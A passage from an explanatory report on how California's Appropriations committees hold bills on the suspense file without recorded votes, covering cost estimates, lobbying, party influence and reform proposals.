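| The committee chair never scheduled a hearing | 668 | 28% |
| The author withdrew it | 364 | 15% |
| It had a hearing, but no second committee or floor session took it up | 274 | 11% |
| A majority of members did not vote | 27 | 1% |
| A majority voted "no" | 25 | 1% |

When a committee votes a bill down, the record shows how each member voted, but a hold leaves no such record. LegiScan's *CA SCA3*, the tracking page for a proposed constitutional amendment on ballot initiatives, shows that the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 7–0 on May 4, 2026, to place the measure on its suspense file, a routine step that implied no judgment of the measure. The committee held it ten days later, and the page lists no roll call for that decision.

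The Assembly's committee does the same, so voters can't check whether their representative agreed. Jonathan Mehta Stein of California Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government, told Kamal that the file lets legislators kill difficult bills without anyone taking a tough vote.

Even legislators can't always find out who killed their bills. Assemblymember Corey Jackson, a Democrat from Moreno Valley, had a child tax credit bill die on the suspense file. When CalMatters asked if he knew who had killed it, he replied, "You don't know in many cases." He called the process non-democratic and corrupt. The Senate's Republican leader, Brian Jones, called the process "anti-democratic" after the Senate committee held his bill on parole for sex offenders, according to CalMatters (2025).

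Lorena Gonzalez, a former chair of the Assembly committee who now leads the California Labor Federation, rejects the charge of secrecy. She told CalMatters that anyone can read the committee's cost estimates and analyses and weigh in. That is true, but it doesn't address what the public can learn about the committee's decision.

Gonzalez also said that policy committee chairs would ask her to kill bills they had not managed to kill themselves, which she resented. In such a case, the public record would show the policy committee approving the bill and Appropriations holding it, with no sign that the policy chair wanted it dead.

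### What the public can see

The public can see:

- the staff's cost estimate and analysis;
- testimony at the first hearing, if there is any;
- the vote that sends the bill to the suspense file;
- the chair's announcement of each result, on video and in transcripts;
- the list of results, which the committee posts later that day;
- the amended text, usually some days afterwards.

The public can't see the talks among the chair, the leadership, the governor's staff and lobbyists, or find out why most individual bills are held. Thad Kousser, a political scientist and former legislative staffer, wrote in *What Democrats Must Give Up to Restore True Majority Rule* (2010) that on the eve of the hearing, each house's top party leaders decide with the chair and staff which bills will get a public vote. Members who resist can lose their seats on the committee, as two senators did in 2005 and two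 more in 2007.

Lobbyists can get more access than most people to those who decide a bill's fate. Micheli told CalMatters that after a bill goes on the file, a lobbyist talks to the committee's staff and members, above all the chair.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee now publishes more about its amendments than it did in 2024. Its August 2024 list gives only "Do pass", "Do pass as amended" or "Hold in committee" for each bill. The 2025 and 2026 lists describe most changes in a line and often show whether they came from the author. For SB 24, a bill on utility costs, the 2025 list separates the author's amendments from the committee's.

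This gain is smaller than it looks because the newer lists mainly put in writing what Wicks used to say aloud. In 2024, she read out a description of the SB 1047 amendments. The Senate Appropriations Committee list for August 2026 still gives only "Do Pass as Amended".

None of the Assembly lists gives a reason for holding a bill. The public records can also contradict each other. The 2025 list marks SB 716, on broadband access, as a two-year bill, but Wicks announces in the CalMatters transcript of the same hearing that it has passed on a B roll call.

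The opening remarks at these hearings give reasons that apply to the whole file. In August 2025, Wicks cited the state's budget constraints. In August 2026, the reasons were duplication of current law and greater needs elsewhere. The CalMatters transcript attributes those lines to Gail Pellerin, another committee member, but this is probably a labelling error, because the lines continue Wicks's introduction and Szigeti attributes remarks on the same theme to Wicks.

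The press sometimes reports the reasons for particular holds. In August 2025, the committee held SB 445, Wiener's bill to speed up permits for high-speed rail. The bill had gone through three Assembly committees in a week, with several rounds of heavy amendments, and utilities and local governments opposed it. Wicks said it "was still a major work in progress", according to LAist's *High-speed rail hits a new snag as lawmakers reject proposal*. Her explanation was about the bill's quality and did not mention its cost.

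Other chairs have said less about their decisions. LAist reported that in 2024 the Senate committee's chair, Anna Caballero, cited only cost and refused to discuss any specific decision, including the one to hold a bill to legalise the use of hallucinogenic drugs.

### Does the committee hold more bills when money is short?

If cost drives the decisions, the committee should hold more bills in bad budget years. The Assembly committee's August results fit this only loosely.

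| August hearing | Budget | Bills held |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Large deficit | 94 of 315 (30%) |
| 2025 | Projected $12 billion deficit in June | 70 of 261 (27%) |
| 2026 | Governor had proposed a balanced two-year budget | 80 of 293 (27%) |

The 2024 figures come from CalMatters. The 2025 count of 70 comes from LAist and appears to include two-year bills. Across both houses, the committees held about a third of the bills in August 2024. Micheli put the average over the previous decade at 25%.

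The committees seem to hold somewhat more bills in a crisis, but they still hold about a quarter in better times. CalMatters reported that the Assembly committee held 169 of 637 bills on May 14, 2026, while Newsom was presenting a balanced budget.

A steady rate doesn't prove that the holds were political. Bills compete for money even without a deficit, and in May 2026 the state expected to lose billions of dollars in federal funding the following year.

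### Cheap bills and amendments unrelated to cost

The $150,000 threshold is so low that the cost of hiring one state employee can send a bill to the suspense file. The committee's leaders therefore have the same power over a bill with a small cost as over one that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The usual defence is that small costs add up and that the committee can set priorities only by looking at all the bills together. Kousser accepts this as a good reason to hold bills until a single hearing, but not as a reason to deny some of them a vote at that hearing.

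Mike Gatto, another former chair of the Assembly committee, told CalMatters that his job was to weigh costs against benefits and make sure the state didn't spend more than it had. By that test, cost alone doesn't decide whether a bill passes. SB 1119, on chatbots and children, passed in August 2026 despite its high cost, and the committee held SB 1106, on AI agents, which had drawn no registered opposition by July. Both results are consistent with Gatto's account, but weighing benefits means judging whether a bill is a good idea, which the policy committees have already done.

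The amendments are better evidence that the committee looks beyond cost. Bills that pass off the file "often (but not always)" do so with amendments that reduce their cost, according to RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 700 Bills* (2026), written for an association of rural counties. The Assembly Appropriations Committee list for August 2026 includes some amendments that cut costs and others that don't appear to:

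- It removed a section of SB 905, on electricity, to reduce the workload of the Public Utilities Commission.
- It made a state agency report less often under SB 1268, on access to the outdoors.
- It allowed dogs to pursue wolves in some circumstances under SB 1135, on wildlife.
- It specified abbreviations and spacing for political advertisements under SB 900.

The changes to SB 905 and SB 1268 would save the state work. The changes involving wolves and advertisements have no obvious connection to state spending, although a one-line description could leave out a fiscal reason.

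Such changes don't break the committee's rules, which let it consider all of a bill's effects. Szigeti notes that the committee's consultants may work with a bill's author on technical clarifications as well as fiscal concerns. Appropriations is also the last committee most bills go through, which makes it equally convenient for fixing mistakes and for settling policy disputes out of public view.

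### Were the 2024 cost estimates inflated?

Judging a bill by its cost is fair only if the estimate is sound. In August 2024, several Democrats and health advocates accused the Newsom administration of exaggerating the cost of four health care bills, all of which then died on the suspense files. CalMatters reported that no Democrat had voted against any of the four.

The estimates came mainly from the Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates health plans. CalMatters asked Michael Genest, finance director under Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, to review them.

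| Bill | What it would have done | Estimated cost | New posts at the department | Genest's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 294 (Wiener) | Automatic review when plans deny young people mental health care | $87.6 million a year by 2028 | 340 | High cost plausible |
| AB 3260 (Pellerin) | Faster review of urgent mental health claims | Nearly $140 million over five years, then $32 million a year | 144 | High cost plausible |
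| SB 999 (Cortese) | Expert review of mental health and addiction claims | $18 million over five years, then about $4 million a year | 13 | Out of line |
| AB 236 (Holden) | Fines for inaccurate lists of in-network doctors | $3.5 million a year after 2029, plus about $24 million at another department | 14 | Out of line |

The department estimated that Wiener's bill would increase its staff by more than half, but it did not explain what the new employees would do or how it had worked out the numbers. Senator Dave Cortese accused state agencies of fabricating their estimates.

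The administration denied inflating the estimates. Rodger Butler, a spokesman for the Health and Human Services Agency, said they were based on real experience of carrying out laws and that bills went through "multiple layers of fiscal review".

Those reviews turned out to involve little independent checking of costs. The Department of Finance told CalMatters that it relied mainly on the agencies' own figures. Policy committees don't check costs, according to Gatto. The Appropriations committees are supposed to, but their published analyses of the four bills only repeated the administration's numbers. An aide to Caballero said that committee consultants do their own analyses. The Assembly staff's work on SB 53 a year later supports that claim, because they gave their own range for a cost that one agency could not break down.

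Genest said he couldn't independently evaluate even the two plausible figures without more detail. He suggested that agencies might inflate estimates to get more money for their budgets, or because the governor's senior staff had told them to oppose certain bills, but he had no proof of either. His review establishes that the agencies didn't explain how they reached their estimates, but it doesn't establish that they exaggerated on purpose.

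Gatto thought the practice was old. He said a greatly exaggerated cost estimate usually means the governor dislikes the bill and would probably veto it. The governor benefits if the committee stops the bill first and takes the blame. Gatto has a framed note in which former governor Jerry Brown thanked him for keeping bills off the governor's desk and wrote "Keep holding" in one corner.

If Gatto is right, cost and politics are hard to separate, because a chair can hold a bill over its official cost while knowing that the figure is really a veto threat.

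### Party and lobbying

Party politics also seems to affect which bills survive. Kousser quotes Patrick Johnston, a former chair of the Senate committee, as saying that leaders use the file partly "to reward or punish members without a public vote".

Kousser and two colleagues used the Assembly's floor votes from 1993–94 to test whether Democratic leaders used the file to stop bills that moderate Democrats and Republicans might pass together. If leaders did, such coalitions should be rarer on bills that had come off the file than on cheaper bills that had never been on it. As predicted, a smaller share of the suspense bills passed with mainly centre-right support (eight bills, or 8%) than of the other bills (84, or 14%).

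The evidence is suggestive but old. Based on the totals those percentages imply, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The two groups of bills also differ in cost, although Kousser got similar results when he compared bills that came from the same committee and had similar fiscal labels. The committee's 2026 results show a similar pattern. It held Republican senators' bills almost three times as often as other bills, though differences in the bills themselves could explain some of that.

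Evidence about lobbying is more direct but harder to interpret. Groups on all sides say they lobby over the file. CalBike, a cycling group, calls the process opaque in *Inside the Black Box of Appropriations* (2023), and also says it works "behind the scenes" to get its own bills released.

Szigeti, writing for the special districts' association, credits the group with leading a "successful" coalition against AB 1564, which would have protected confidential talks between workers and union representatives. The Senate committee held that bill in August 2026. On the same day, the committee passed four workplace technology bills that the association was fighting or trying to change, including SB 947, on automated decisions at work. An interest group that claims credit for a hold may have caused it, or may have opposed a bill that was going to fail anyway.

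The overlap between Anthropic's letter and the SB 1047 amendments is stronger evidence of influence, but it doesn't show whether the committee would otherwise have held the bill. To settle that, researchers would need records of the private talks, or a comparison of many bills with similar costs but different opponents.

### Attempts to change the process

Kousser proposed keeping the suspense file but requiring a public committee vote on every bill. He also wanted to stop leaders from replacing committee members to get their way. Each house could make both changes in its own rules, although he expected leaders to resist because the rules give them power. Alternatively, he suggested a constitutional amendment, possibly combined with one letting a simple majority pass the budget. Voters approved the budget change in November 2010, but the committees still hold bills without a vote.

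In 2018, Assemblymember Melissa Melendez, a Republican, proposed a stricter rule. The California Legislature's *Assembly Constitutional Amendment No. 23* (2018) would have required committees to take a roll-call vote on every bill they heard and banned them from holding bills without one. A chair whose committee broke the rule would have lost their seat on the committee for the rest of the session. The proposal needed a two-thirds vote in each house and then the voters' approval. LegiScan's *CA ACA23* (2018) lists no action after the proposal came back from the printer, the day after Melendez introduced it.

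Neither plan would have required the committee to give written reasons. A roll call would show who stopped a bill but not why. Melendez's rule also applied only to bills that got a hearing, so a chair could have avoided it by never scheduling one.

Colorado voters tried something similar in 1988, when they approved the "Give a Vote to Every Legislator" amendment by 72% to 28%. The amendment took away leaders' power to kill bills without a public vote. Kousser reports that more moderate coalitions formed in the next session. Peverill Squire, a political scientist at the University of Missouri, told Kamal that such rules make legislatures less efficient and may not make them much more open, because leaders have other ways to prevent a real debate.

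Proposition 54, which California voters approved in 2016, requires a bill's final text to be online for 72 hours before either house's final vote, as Government Technology explained. This gives the public time to read suspense-file amendments before the floor vote, but it doesn't affect bills that the committee holds.

In December 2024, legislative leaders cut the number of bills a member can introduce in a session, from 50 to 35 in the Assembly and from 40 to 35 in the Senate. Mehta Stein hoped this would give committee staff more time for each bill and make authors more likely to demand answers. The suspense files have not shrunk so far. The two committees decided 830 bills in August 2024 and 854 in August 2026.
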